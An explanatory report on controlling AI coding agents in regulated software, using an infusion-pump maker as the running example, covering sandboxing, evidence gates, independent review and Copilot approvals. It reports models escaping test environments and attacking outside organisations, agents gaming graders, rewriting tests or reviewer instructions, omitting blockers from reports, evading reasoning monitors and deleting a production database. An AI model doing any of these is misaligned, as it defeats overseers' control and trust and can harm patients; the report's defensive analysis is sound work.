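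Short-lived credentials limit the harm an agent can do with a key it was given or found. PCI DSS recommends that companies consider granting privileged access only when someone needs it and revoking it straight afterwards. The pump company could issue a token that works for one repository and expires after an hour. After that hour, a copy left in a log file would no longer work, and an agent couldn't reuse a token from an earlier task.

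An agent can delete a database in a second if its token allows it, even if the token expires within an hour. The token's permissions therefore matter more than how long it lasts. A read-only token valid for a week may be safer than a five-minute one with full administrative rights. The agent should also have its own identity, with its own entries in the log, so that the company can revoke its access without locking out an engineer.

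Synthetic data, meaning invented records that resemble real ones, limits what an agent can expose. If every patient in the development database is fictitious, the agent can read, copy or delete all the records without harming anyone's privacy or treatment. PCI DSS warns about data that only looks harmless. Card issuers often reuse the number of an expired card with a new date, so a company has to confirm that old numbers are inactive before treating them as safe. Synthetic data doesn't stop an agent from reaching real data elsewhere, and it may leave out the unusual cases that break software.

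The last layer is a deployment identity that the agent cannot use, and it is the only account that can write to production. It belongs to the release pipeline, which stores the account's key where the agent can't read it and uses the key only to deploy versions that have passed the gates. If Replit had worked this way, any attempt by the agent to delete the live database would have failed. This is probably the most valuable layer for protecting production, because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions or misunderstands which environment it is in.

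An agent might still get around separate environments by editing the pipeline so that the trusted account runs the agent's commands. Soualhi and Suleiman found that some agents' pull requests alter both the application and its deployment infrastructure, which suggests that this access is common enough to matter. The company should keep the release steps where the agent can't change them, or at least require separate approval for any edit to them. Separate environments also don't stop a harmful change that the reviewers approve, and they offer little protection if the company uses a second agent to repair faults in production, since that agent needs some access to do its job.

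Multiple layers of separation offer more protection if they fail for different reasons. If two layers each fail on one run in 100, and the failures are independent, both will fail on one run in 10,000. But the true figure could be much closer to one in 100, because one administrator may have misconfigured both layers from the same template, or an agent that gets past the first may go on to try the second. A company gains more from layers that work in different ways and that different people maintain than from several copies of the same barrier.

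### When agents left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises both incidents.

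Both incidents happened while the companies were testing their models, so they don't show how often an agent doing routine programming would leave its sandbox. Calculating a rate would also require the number of tests that passed without incident. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic know their own models better than any pump manufacturer could, and their containment failed. A manufacturer that builds a sandbox from standard parts should therefore plan for possible failure too. It could, for example, record the agent's network connections on a machine outside the sandbox, raise an alarm at any unexpected connection, and have a way to end the run and revoke the agent's credentials at once.

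The victims in both cases were other organisations. CM-4(1) and PCI DSS 6.5.3 mainly protect a company's own production system from its own testing, and an agent could leave that system untouched while it attacked someone else's. A company that applies these rules to agents therefore also has to limit outgoing connections, even from an environment that holds no valuable data and has no link to production.

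The European Commission has treated the incidents as a possible breach of the EU's AI Act. Its AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, sent both companies requests for information. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews report, the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

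By early December the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, a spokesperson told Bloomberg. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings as early as that month, or possibly in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

It is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question, and lawyers disagree, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption seems to rest on much the same assumption as the older rules on environments, that something still under test can't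 hurt anybody outside. If the exemption does cover these incidents, the Act would offer little protection against an agent that escapes before release.

### How closely should testing resemble production?

Stricter separation can hide faults by making the test environment less like production. If the pump company's invented patients are all adults, no test will show that a flow rate of 0.4 millilitres per hour rounds to zero. A migration that takes a second on 1,000 invented records may lock the real database for an hour if it holds 40 million. If the test firewall is looser than the production firewall, a new feature may work in testing but fail to connect on the ward.

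The PCI Security Standards Council recognises a version of this limit. *Can PCI DSS compliance be determined by testing only pre-production environments* answers no, because an assessor could not perform many tests there and can't confirm that all requirements are in place until the environment is in use. This guidance is about assessing security rather than testing each change, but the same reasoning applies. Some faults appear only in live use, which is one reason for staged release.

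Copying production in full to solve this problem would bring the danger back. A complete copy includes patient records, and often also the live system's passwords and connections. An agent testing in such a copy could send a real order to a real pump. The company would need to protect the copy as strictly as production, as PCI DSS requires for any test environment with live card numbers, so keeping the agent out of production would gain it little.

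An agent that lacks suitable data in its test environment may look for better data elsewhere, whereas a human tester would complain to a colleague. Good synthetic data therefore helps contain an agent, because it gives the agent fewer reasons to look outside its environment.

The company can avoid some of this conflict by deciding separately whether to copy each part of the production environment. It can reproduce the database structure, software versions, firewall rules and pump models exactly, while replacing the records and every credential. To make the invented data more realistic, somebody with authorised access to production can look up the smallest flow rates, the longest drug names and the number of records, and build test cases from those. That person must still check that no rare combination of values identifies a real patient.

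A company can also test changes under near-production conditions without giving the agent direct access to that environment. The agent works in a sparse development sandbox and submits its change, and the pipeline runs the tests in staging and sends back the results. The agent's code still runs with whatever access staging has, so staging needs its own barrier against production and the internet. Test results can expose data too, because an error message can include the record that caused the error. If staging holds any real data, the company should filter the messages before they reach the agent, although this will remove some detail that would have helped the agent correct the fault.

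## What evidence should a gate require for an agent's change?

After a contained agent finishes its work, someone has to decide whether the change is good enough to promote. Regulated companies settle part of that decision in advance. Following FDA's advice, device makers write down the expected result of each test before running it, then record the actual result and the software version tested. A tester who has written that the pump must reject 5.04 can't decide that 5.04 is close enough after seeing the pump accept it.

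This matters more when one agent writes the code, the tests and the report. In a human team, a tester who reads the requirement differently may well notice a programmer's misunderstanding. An agent can carry a misunderstanding through all its work. Suppose the pump company gives an agent the one-decimal display change, and the agent edits the shared rounding function, as the programmer did. When the function's existing test fails, the agent changes the expected result, reruns everything and reports that the display works and all tests pass. The report is accurate, but the pump now accepts rates slightly above the maximum.

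Frozen criteria would interrupt this sequence. The company first approves the new display requirement and its tests, then stores them with the existing tests where the agent can read but not alter them. When the old rounding test fails, the agent can either write a separate function for the display or ask to change the baseline. If it asks, a person has to consider why a display change needs a different result from a function that the limit check relies on. The agent can add its own tests, but they don't replace the approved ones.

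Freezing slows a team down, because developers often find out what a requirement should have been by trying to build it, and every corrected test then needs approval. Freezing also preserves mistakes. If the company had frozen its original requirement to round to whole numbers, the version that gives a newborn no medicine would have passed every test.

### Koch's evidence model

In *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, Koch (2026) turns these habits into rules that a program can apply. Koch treats an agent's statements about its work as claims and defines when evidence may count as support for them. The evidence must pass six steps, and passing one doesn't imply passing the next.

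| Step | What it means | How the pump company's evidence could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The evidence exists | The agent reports that tests passed, but there is no log |
| Structurally complete | It has the right format and every required field | The log doesn't name the software version |
| Sufficient for the required properties | Trusted sources cover everything the claim needs | The log covers the display but not the dose limit |
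| Admissible for state and policy | It concerns this exact version under the current rules, and is recent and independent enough | The log comes from a build made before the last edit |
| Eligible for this gate | All required claims have evidence, and the approvals, risks and exceptions are in order | Nobody has assessed a known fault |
| Effect-authorized | A last check just before release confirms that nothing has changed | Someone edited the settings after the approval |

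Evidence is admissible only if it belongs to one exact version. Koch identifies what was tested by its kind (such as a commit, a firmware image or a document), its name and its digest. A digest is a short code computed from the contents, and it changes if a single character changes. If the agent corrects a spelling mistake in the display code after the tests, the digest no longer matches the one in the log. The company then has to rerun the tests or show that nothing they depend on has changed. If it doesn't know what the tests depend on, Koch's rules require it to retest more.

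The evidence must also match a frozen baseline, which Koch writes as B = (R, C, ρ, π, P). R stands for the requirements, C for the acceptance criteria, ρ for the assessed risk, π for the digest of the policy in force, and P for the definitions of the properties that evidence can establish. The baseline freezes when proving begins. A team can propose different criteria after a failed test, but these apply only in a later cycle, after someone with authority has reviewed them.

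Another rule prevents a source of evidence from deciding what its own results mean:

TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))

Here e is one item of evidence with a passing result, such as a test log. The set properties(e) contains the properties that e is labeled as establishing. The tool or person that produced e is source(e), and Cap(source(e)) is the set of properties that this source can establish, according to a profile the agent can't edit. The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets, so TrustedProps(e) contains only the properties that appear both on the label and in the profile.

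Each claim c has a set of required properties, Req(c). The evidence is sufficient if the trusted properties of the passing items that support c together include everything in Req(c), and no supporting item reports a failure or an error. The second condition is useful with agents, which can rerun an unreliable test until it passes. The earlier failures still make the evidence insufficient, provided that the pipeline keeps the log and the agent can't leave them out.

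At the pump company, the agent submits the log of its display tests and labels it with two properties, "shows one decimal place" and "enforces the dose limit". The profile for display tests contains only the first, so the log counts as evidence only for that property. The claim about the dose limit still has no evidence, so the change can't proceed. In the strict version of the rules, the program rejects the entire log because its label includes a property outside the profile, and the agent has to resubmit it with an accurate label. Profiles also prevent a unit test from counting as human approval and a static analyser from establishing that a device suits its intended use.

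However, the rule checks the kind of evidence, not the quality of the test. Suppose the agent next runs the existing limit tests, whose profile does include "enforces the dose limit". They pass because none covers a rate just above the maximum, and the program accepts the claim. The company could have defined a narrower property, such as "rejects the smallest rate above the maximum", but only if someone had thought of it. Koch excludes incorrect requirements from the model's scope and accepts that its results can be no better than the requirements and test methods behind them.

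Koch has not shown that the model improves results in production. The tests published with the reference code show that a program can apply the rules consistently, but not that fewer defects reach users. Koch proposes a field study that would compare the model with ordinary review on escaped defects, speed and reviewers' effort. Until someone runs it, a company has good reason to adopt exact versions and frozen criteria, which regulated industries have long used, but less reason to build a full set of property profiles.

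### Changes that pass their tests and still fall short

The best evidence on how far to trust passing tests comes from *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, where an issue counts as solved if the agent's code passes a set of tests. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

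The maintainers would have refused about half of the passing changes, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. METR measured that inconsistency by giving them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged, and they accepted 68%. The adjustment divides an agent's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

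Some of these refusals would matter more to a pump company than others. The maintainers' reasons ranged from untidy code to breaking other parts of the program to not fixing the reported problem. Untidy code doesn't harm a patient directly, though it can make the next change riskier. The rounding fault is a clear case of breaking another part of the program. The comparison also put the agents at a disadvantage, because they had a single attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Current models probably do better, especially on code quality, which accounted for most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5.

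Studies that count only plain failures find lower rates. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) cites a stricter retest in which 29.6% of apparently correct fixes were wrong or broke existing behaviour. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that agents can pass 5.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the issue at all, because the tests don't cover enough cases.

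A company can turn some of what reviewers look for into tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026), a newer benchmark, includes tests based on demands that maintainers made during code review, such as staying compatible with existing code. Many repairs that passed the functional tests failed these. If the pump company's reviewers keep asking whether an edit touches a safety check, for instance, the pipeline could test for that before a reviewer sees the change.

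Tests that an agent writes for its own change need checking too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which agents tried to make programs faster. Of 30 merged changes, 18 achieved the improvement and 9 brought no significant gain or made matters worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code. Ordinary tests of behaviour should pass both before and after a speed-up, so they can't show that the program became faster.

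The pipeline can catch this by also running each new test on the old version. A test for the pump's new display format should fail on the old version. If it passes, it provides no evidence about the change. Bhati describes a similar filter that Meta uses for AI-generated tests. In one evaluation on Instagram, 75% of the generated test cases built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% covered code that the existing tests had missed. A company that counted generated tests as evidence without filtering them would have greatly overestimated its evidence.

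Bhati also cites a study of long programming tasks in which agents exploited weaknesses in the grading in 13.8% of runs, which is another reason to keep the approved tests out of an agent's reach. But approved tests can also be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that a leading model didn't consistently solve, and found material problems with the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. The share across the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit covered only tasks the model had struggled with. Still, a company that freezes its tests needs a way for a developer or an agent to challenge one, and someone else should decide whether the challenge is right.

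### What agents leave out of their reports

An agent usually finishes by describing what it did. One reason for a gate not to rely on that description is that it may omit problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

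An omission is harder to catch than a false statement, because a reviewer has no sentence to check. Suppose the pump company's agent can't find the file that simulates the motor, skips the dose-limit tests that need it, and reports only that all the display tests passed. A reviewer who reads this quickly will assume that the limit tests passed too. The company can guard against this by listing the required results in advance and having the pipeline treat a missing result as a failure, whether or not the agent mentions the file.

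OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. These instructions are useful, but like the freeze on Replit, they work only if the agent follows them. Reading the agent's written reasoning is not dependable either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of that reasoning in some tests.

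Agents also declare work finished without having checked it. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) analysed 45 sessions in which one developer used GitHub Copilot's agent for real work. It estimates that 23.4% of the exchanges in which the agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The agent also marked 322 to-do items as complete after making edits for them. For 186 of these (57.8%), it ran no check between making the edits and marking the item complete.

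Khan and K S counted even a quick run of the edited program as a check, and formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks they found. But their data can't show what the developer tested by hand, and an unchecked edit may still be correct. They also studied only one developer working on one product, so the results may not apply to other teams. Still, Koch's digests would automatically expose any edit made after the last test, because the final version would have no matching test result.

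A reviewer can still use the agent's report to see what the agent was trying to do and where to look first. If the agent reports an obstacle, the company should generally take it seriously, because the agent gains little by inventing one. But the company should not treat the agent's claim that "all tests pass" as evidence when the pipeline could run the tests itself.

### Build records, static analysis and proof

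Signed build records help a company show that it is shipping the program it tested. SLSA, a specification for such records, covers the build's output, the system that built it, the instructions and settings used, and the components that went into it. The in-toto framework lets each tool in the pipeline produce a verifiable record of the step it carried out. Together they can show that the file going onto the pumps was built from the approved commit, on the approved build server, and that nobody has altered it since.

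But the version with the rounding fault would have a perfect build record. As Koch points out, build provenance doesn't show that software meets its requirements or that anyone with authority approved it. And if the agent can use the build server's signing key, it can produce a valid record for any program, so the company should guard that key as strictly as the deployment key.

Static analysis examines code without running it. It is good at finding known kinds of mistakes across an entire program, including passwords in the code and components with published vulnerabilities. Bhati reports that GitHub now runs such checks on coding agents' changes before the agents finalise a pull request. GitHub says an earlier version for its own agent prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities. A static analyser could have helped the pump company by listing every part of the program that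 calls the rounding function. It would not have flagged the comparison of a rounded rate with a dose limit as dangerous unless someone had written a rule for it.

Formal proof can go further than testing because it covers every input the specification describes. Suppose the specification states that, for every requested rate r and maximum m, the pump must not start if r is greater than m. An attempt to prove this about the faulty software would fail, and a proof tool might return r = 5.04 and m = 5.0 as a counterexample, even if nobody had thought to test a value just above the limit.

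Such methods used to require rare skills and a lot of time, but AI is making them more practical. *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Project C2 from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which combines language models with proof tools such as Lean. C2 reads the code and documentation to work out what the program should do, then tries to prove that the code always does it. If the proof fails, C2 writes an ordinary test to confirm that the bug is real. AWS tried C2 on 22 open-source projects and found numerous flaws, including one in a data store used by payment systems that could have led to customers being charged twice.

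A proof shows only that the code satisfies the specification. If the specification requires the pump to reject a rate whose *rounded* value exceeds the maximum, the faulty software passes. A tool that infers the specification from the code could easily produce such a requirement, because it may treat the fault as intended behaviour. The company also can't learn from a proof that newborns need rates below 0.5 millilitres per hour, or that a nurse will misread the screen. A proof about source code applies to the pump only if the compiler and the hardware behave as the proof assumes. For an agent's change to a dose limit, a person who understands the drug should therefore approve the specification before anyone attempts a proof.

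### Which records need a person?

One objection is that these records may become a formality. Device makers already have this problem. The Johner Institute has seen companies keep one specification for auditors and another for developers. Agents could make it worse because they can write a fluent two-page risk assessment in seconds for a change that nobody has analysed.

The objection is much weaker against records that tools produce while they work than against documents written afterward. Khan and K S built a prototype that condensed more than five months of agent activity into a log of about 15 megabytes, and a laptop checked the whole log for tampering in about a third of a second. Keeping such evidence therefore takes little storage or computing time, but the company must filter it first, because the raw records in 16 of the 45 sessions contained text that looked like passwords or access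 keys.

The pump company could divide the work like this:

| Evidence | What the pipeline can record | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | Their version, and any attempt to change them | Whether they describe a safe pump |
| Test results | Each result with its digest, missing tests, and new tests that also pass on the old code | Whether the tests cover the likely ways to cause harm |
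| Build record | The source, build system, settings and components | Which build systems to trust |
| Static analysis | Warnings, and every use of an edited function | Whether a warning matters on a ward |
| Formal proof | Whether the proof succeeds | Whether the specification is right |
| Known faults | A list of open reports | Whether each fault is safe to release |

A person doesn't have to make all of these judgements for every change. Once the company has approved the dose-limit tests and decided which build server to trust, those decisions hold for hundreds of edits, until something they depend on changes. An edit to a help page can go through on the automatic records alone, but a person should review the criteria again when an edit affects the limit check. The company saves reviewers' time by not asking them to copy version numbers or confirm that a log exists.

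People sometimes let a change through although a test result is missing, for example because the test equipment has broken down and a hospital urgently needs a correction. Koch's model then requires an authenticated exception with a limited scope and an end date, and the gate records the result as "waived", not "pass". If the same test is waived repeatedly, either the test is poor or the staff have got used to ignoring it, and the company should find out which.

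## Who may approve an agent's change?

Even with good evidence, someone must still judge a change at the gate, and regulated industries restrict who that can be. FDA's 2002 validation guidance relies on independence of review, the principle that whoever made a change should not judge it. FDA warns that "self-validation is extremely difficult" and considers independent evaluation better whenever possible, especially for higher-risk products.

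The pump company's programmer believes that the rounding function is used only for the display, so rereading the edit more carefully wouldn't help. A colleague may not share that belief.

FDA suggests getting independent review from an outside firm, or from staff who took no part in the design or its implementation but know enough to evaluate it. A company can easily neglect the need for that knowledge. The pump company's sales manager, for example, is independent of the code but would not find the fault. FDA accepts that smaller firms may have to be creative in keeping review independent, and its guidance does not require a separate reviewer for every edit.

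Segregation of duties divides permissions so that no single person or program can both make and release a change. Without it, a programmer at the pump company could release software before even an excellent reviewer had seen it. The protection in the payment card rules depends on two people having to collude, but an engineer could get around it alone by running one agent to write a change and another to approve it. A company therefore has to make sure that different people control the accounts that write and approve changes, and that no agent can use a login with approval rights.

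### What a signature records

21 CFR Part 11, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, sets the rules for signatures on electronic records that FDA requires. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Each signature must be unique to one individual, and nobody else may reuse it. FDA also expects companies to validate the systems that manage these signatures, partly to ensure that the systems can detect invalid or altered records.

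The meaning of a signature is easy to overlook. If the record of the display change contains only an engineer's name and a time, an investigator can't tell whether the engineer wrote the code, read it or agreed to its release.

An agent can't give this kind of signature, because it isn't an individual who can take responsibility. The company can still record what the agent did: its name and model version, the instructions it received and who wrote them. "Authorship" beside the engineer's name would then mean that the engineer directed the work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that public records rarely show which model wrote or reviewed a change, so outsiders can't tell whether a model has reviewed its own work. It recommends that tools record the products, model versions and human involvement. GitHub announced part of this in November in *Copilot code review*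 (2026), which describes data fields that identify reviews and comments by Copilot, its AI coding assistant.

### The person who wrote the prompt

Under FDA's principle, the person who prompted the agent is closer to an author than to an independent reviewer. The engineer who asked the pump company's agent for the one-decimal display didn't type the code and may be reading it for the first time, but the engineer chose the task and wrote the request, which left out the dose limit. If the misunderstanding began with the request, the engineer will probably bring it to the review.

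GitHub, where many companies store code and handle pull requests, takes the same view of its own agent, Copilot. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count, so someone else has to approve it. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* gives the purpose as "an independent review before merge".

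This rule works only if GitHub has a record of who prompted the agent. An engineer could run a different agent on a laptop and let it submit its work through a separate account. The engineer's approval might then count as a colleague's.

A reviewer can also become an author of the change. On GitHub, a reviewer can ask Copilot for corrections in a comment, and Copilot's own review comments have a button that sends them to the agent to carry out. A reviewer who writes "move the rounding into a new function" has designed part of the change. If a reviewer has directed a substantial rewrite, somebody else should review the result, but a spelling correction doesn't require a new reviewer.

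FDA holds the manufacturer as a whole ultimately responsible for showing that its software is validated, however it distributes the work and wherever its components come from. A manufacturer that buys an agent from a supplier keeps that responsibility.

Inside GitHub, the developer who hits "Merge" is responsible for the change. This gives every change an owner, but it is hard on a developer who merges correct code for a requirement that somebody else got wrong. Separate signatures for the requirement, the code review and the release would show more accurately who decided what.

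What a company rewards may matter too, because an engineer whose employer rewards AI use for its own sake has a reason to approve an agent's work without careful review. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that Amazon has revised its role guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use.

### Copilot as an approver

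In September 2026, GitHub began to let Copilot approve pull requests. Copilot could already comment on them, but only people could approve them (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*). The feature is in public preview and is off by default (GitHub, 2026, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*). Every Copilot review now assesses whether the change is ready, but this assessment has no effect by itself. If administrators turn approvals on, Copilot's approval counts towards the number that the repository requires. A new commit cancels it, as it would a person's approval. Administrators can turn the feature off for an enterprise or organisation, and a repository's administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

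With the feature turned on, Copilot's approval can now be the only one in a repository that requires one, and a repository that requires two can have one person look at a change instead of two. A company that wants Copilot's opinion without losing a human reviewer could raise the required number by one or name the people who must approve. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files.

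Smith suggests that a team could let Copilot approve changes to documentation and test fixtures and leave authentication and payment code to people. But file paths are only a rough guide to danger. The pump's rounding function might sit in a folder called "display", where an administrator could reasonably let Copilot approve changes. Test files can matter just as much, because an agent whose change fails a test can rewrite the test.

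The instructions that Copilot follows are another weak point. Companies can store guidance for it alongside the code, such as which patterns are intentional and which parts need closer scrutiny. According to GitHub, Copilot reads this guidance from the branch under review so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. An agent with access to the whole repository can therefore rewrite its reviewer's instructions in the same pull request as its code.

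This could happen without any intent to deceive. While documenting the display change, the pump company's agent might add a note that the limit check rounds its input by design, and Copilot could then mistake the fault for intended behaviour. The company should send every pull request that touches these files to a person and disregard Copilot's approval.

Copilot can also review its own changes. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's cloud agent. Microsoft states that pull requests created by Copilot require human approval before merging. A company that turns on automated approval should test whether its settings still enforce this requirement, because administrators can relax some of GitHub's other protections. By default, a person must approve before automated workflows run on the agent's changes, since those workflows may have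 access to passwords and tokens. GitHub added a setting that removes this step (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

### Do different reviewers make different mistakes?

A second reviewer is useful if it notices what the first one missed. Engineers once hoped for something similar from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority's answer wins. The method assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, using 27 programs that people at two universities had written from one specification. In a million tests, the individual programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they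 would have if failures were independent.

The programmers had worked separately, but they had read the same specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such shared failures to shared readings of ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar reasoning. At the pump company, two models given the request "show the flow rate to one decimal place" could both treat it as a display change. However, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who also found that versions did not fail independently but concluded that using several may still usefully improve reliability.

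Language models share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company. They were also more correlated between more accurate models, even after allowing for the company, so pairing the two best models on the market may not provide much independence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and several Claude models, which sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, but its sample was too small to be conclusive.

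A model may catch in review what it overlooked while writing. *Broken by Default* (2026) returned 89 pieces of code to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. A proof tool had shown that all 89 were vulnerable. The models flagged 70 and missed 19, or 21%. A review by the same model is therefore worth running, though this result probably overstates how well it works. The prompt specified what kind of problem to look for, and since every sample was vulnerable, a model that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

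Models' favouritism towards their own code seems to be a smaller problem than shared errors. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's on 75% of items, while two other judges, Gemini and DeepSeek, chose Claude's on about 64%. The difference nearly disappeared when the experimenters gave all the code the same style.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the most direct test of a second model. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But this pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside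 model did no better than the original. Whether the original model reviewed its work in the same conversation or a new one also made no significant difference, so a company shouldn't count a fresh session as independent review.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose 100 faults reach review, and each of two AI reviewers misses 40 of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer also misses 40% of the 40 that got past the first, which leaves 16. If their misses are correlated, more get through:

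share that both miss = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share that each reviewer misses, and φ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same faults. With m = 0.4:

| Correlation φ | Faults both miss, of 100 | Extra faults the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 34 | 6 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 |

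At a correlation of 0.5, the second AI reviewer catches half as many of the first reviewer's misses as it would if it were independent. A weaker reviewer with different blind spots can catch more. Suppose a nurse or a pharmacist misses 60 of the 100 faults, but independently of the AI. That person would catch 16 of the first reviewer's 40 misses, compared with 12 for the second AI reviewer. These numbers are invented, and the real correlation probably varies with the kind of fault.

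Adding a second model brought a modest gain in GitHub's own test. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs in a benchmark of 219 proposed changes, while the best setup with a single model caught 61.3%. Two independent reviewers who each caught 61.3% would together catch 85%. The models' tendency to miss the same bugs doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap, because GitHub allowed $3 per review in both cases and the two models had to share it. Even with both models, about a third of the critical bugs got through.

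How the tool combines its reviewers' findings also matters. Copilot's cheapest tier, Lite, runs four reviewers and publishes a finding only when enough of them report it. This reduces false alarms, but it can discard a fault that only one reviewer noticed, which is the kind of fault a company adds a different reviewer to catch. The most thorough tier, Max, uses eight reviewers across three models, and another AI reviewer checks and combines their findings. GitHub estimates that Max catches 67% of issues at a median cost of $7.90 per review, and that Lite catches 57% at $0.19. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because GitHub tested Max only on reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft. For a change near the dose limit, the pump company would do better to have someone examine every finding that only one reviewer reports than to let the reviewers vote.

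Besides choosing a different model, the company can make the second reviewer's errors less like the first's by giving the second reviewer different material. For example, it can provide the list of hazards and every use of the edited function, but leave out the agent's account of what it did. A reviewer who starts from the hazard "rate above the drug's maximum" has a reason to look at the limit check, regardless of what was requested.

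### Must a person sign every release?

Some people want a named human to be accountable for every release. Smith observes that a tool doesn't get fired or attend the meeting after something breaks. A person who may have to explain an overdose to a hospital has a strong reason to stop a release that looks wrong. People also learn how far to trust a colleague. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) notes that a reviewer can get to know a human author's strengths and weaknesses, while a language model's competence is uneven and varies unpredictably. Because reviewing models share errors, adding more of them can't fully replace a person who knows how nurses use the pump.

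Others would accept automated approval for some changes. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere* reports that more than one in five code reviews on the platform now involve an agent. Having a person approve a spelling correction in a help page adds delay and very little safety. If that person hasn't read the change, the signature gives the company someone to hold accountable but doesn't make the pump safer. An AI reviewer at least examines every change, usually within minutes, and finds real bugs.

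The two sides are partly talking about different gates. One release of the pump software may contain 40 merged changes. The company can let Copilot approve the help-page edits, require an independent person to approve any edit that affects a dose limit, and still have a named person sign for the whole release. This seems the best arrangement for a device maker, since it keeps someone accountable without asking that person to read every line.

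How much the signer has to know about the 40 changes is still disputed. Because Part 11 requires the meaning of a signature to be stated, the company could define "release approval" to mean that the signer has confirmed that every change passed its gate and has personally read those that affect a risk control. It shouldn't let that person sign as "reviewer" of all 40 changes after reading only three.

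## Can human review keep pace, and do approvals prevent failures?

A person who signs for a change to a dose limit needs time to read it, and agents can submit changes faster than people can read them. Suppose the pump company's reviewers can handle 40 changes a day, and its programmers and agents together submit 32. The reviewers have a fifth of their time to spare, yet changes still wait, because several may arrive in the same hour or one may take all morning to read. A standard model of queues gives the average wait:

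mean delay = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the average number of changes the reviewers can finish per day if they never run out of work. Arrivals are the average number of changes submitted per day. Delay is the time from submission to the end of the review, in working hours, based on an eight-hour day.

| Arrivals per day | Reviewers' time in use | Mean delay | Changes waiting or under review, on average |
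|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 80% | 1/8 day (1 hour) | 4 |
| 36 | 90% | 1/4 day (2 hours) | 9 |
| 38 | 95% | 1/2 day (4 hours) | 19 |
| 39 | 97.5% | 1 day | 39 |
| 40 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

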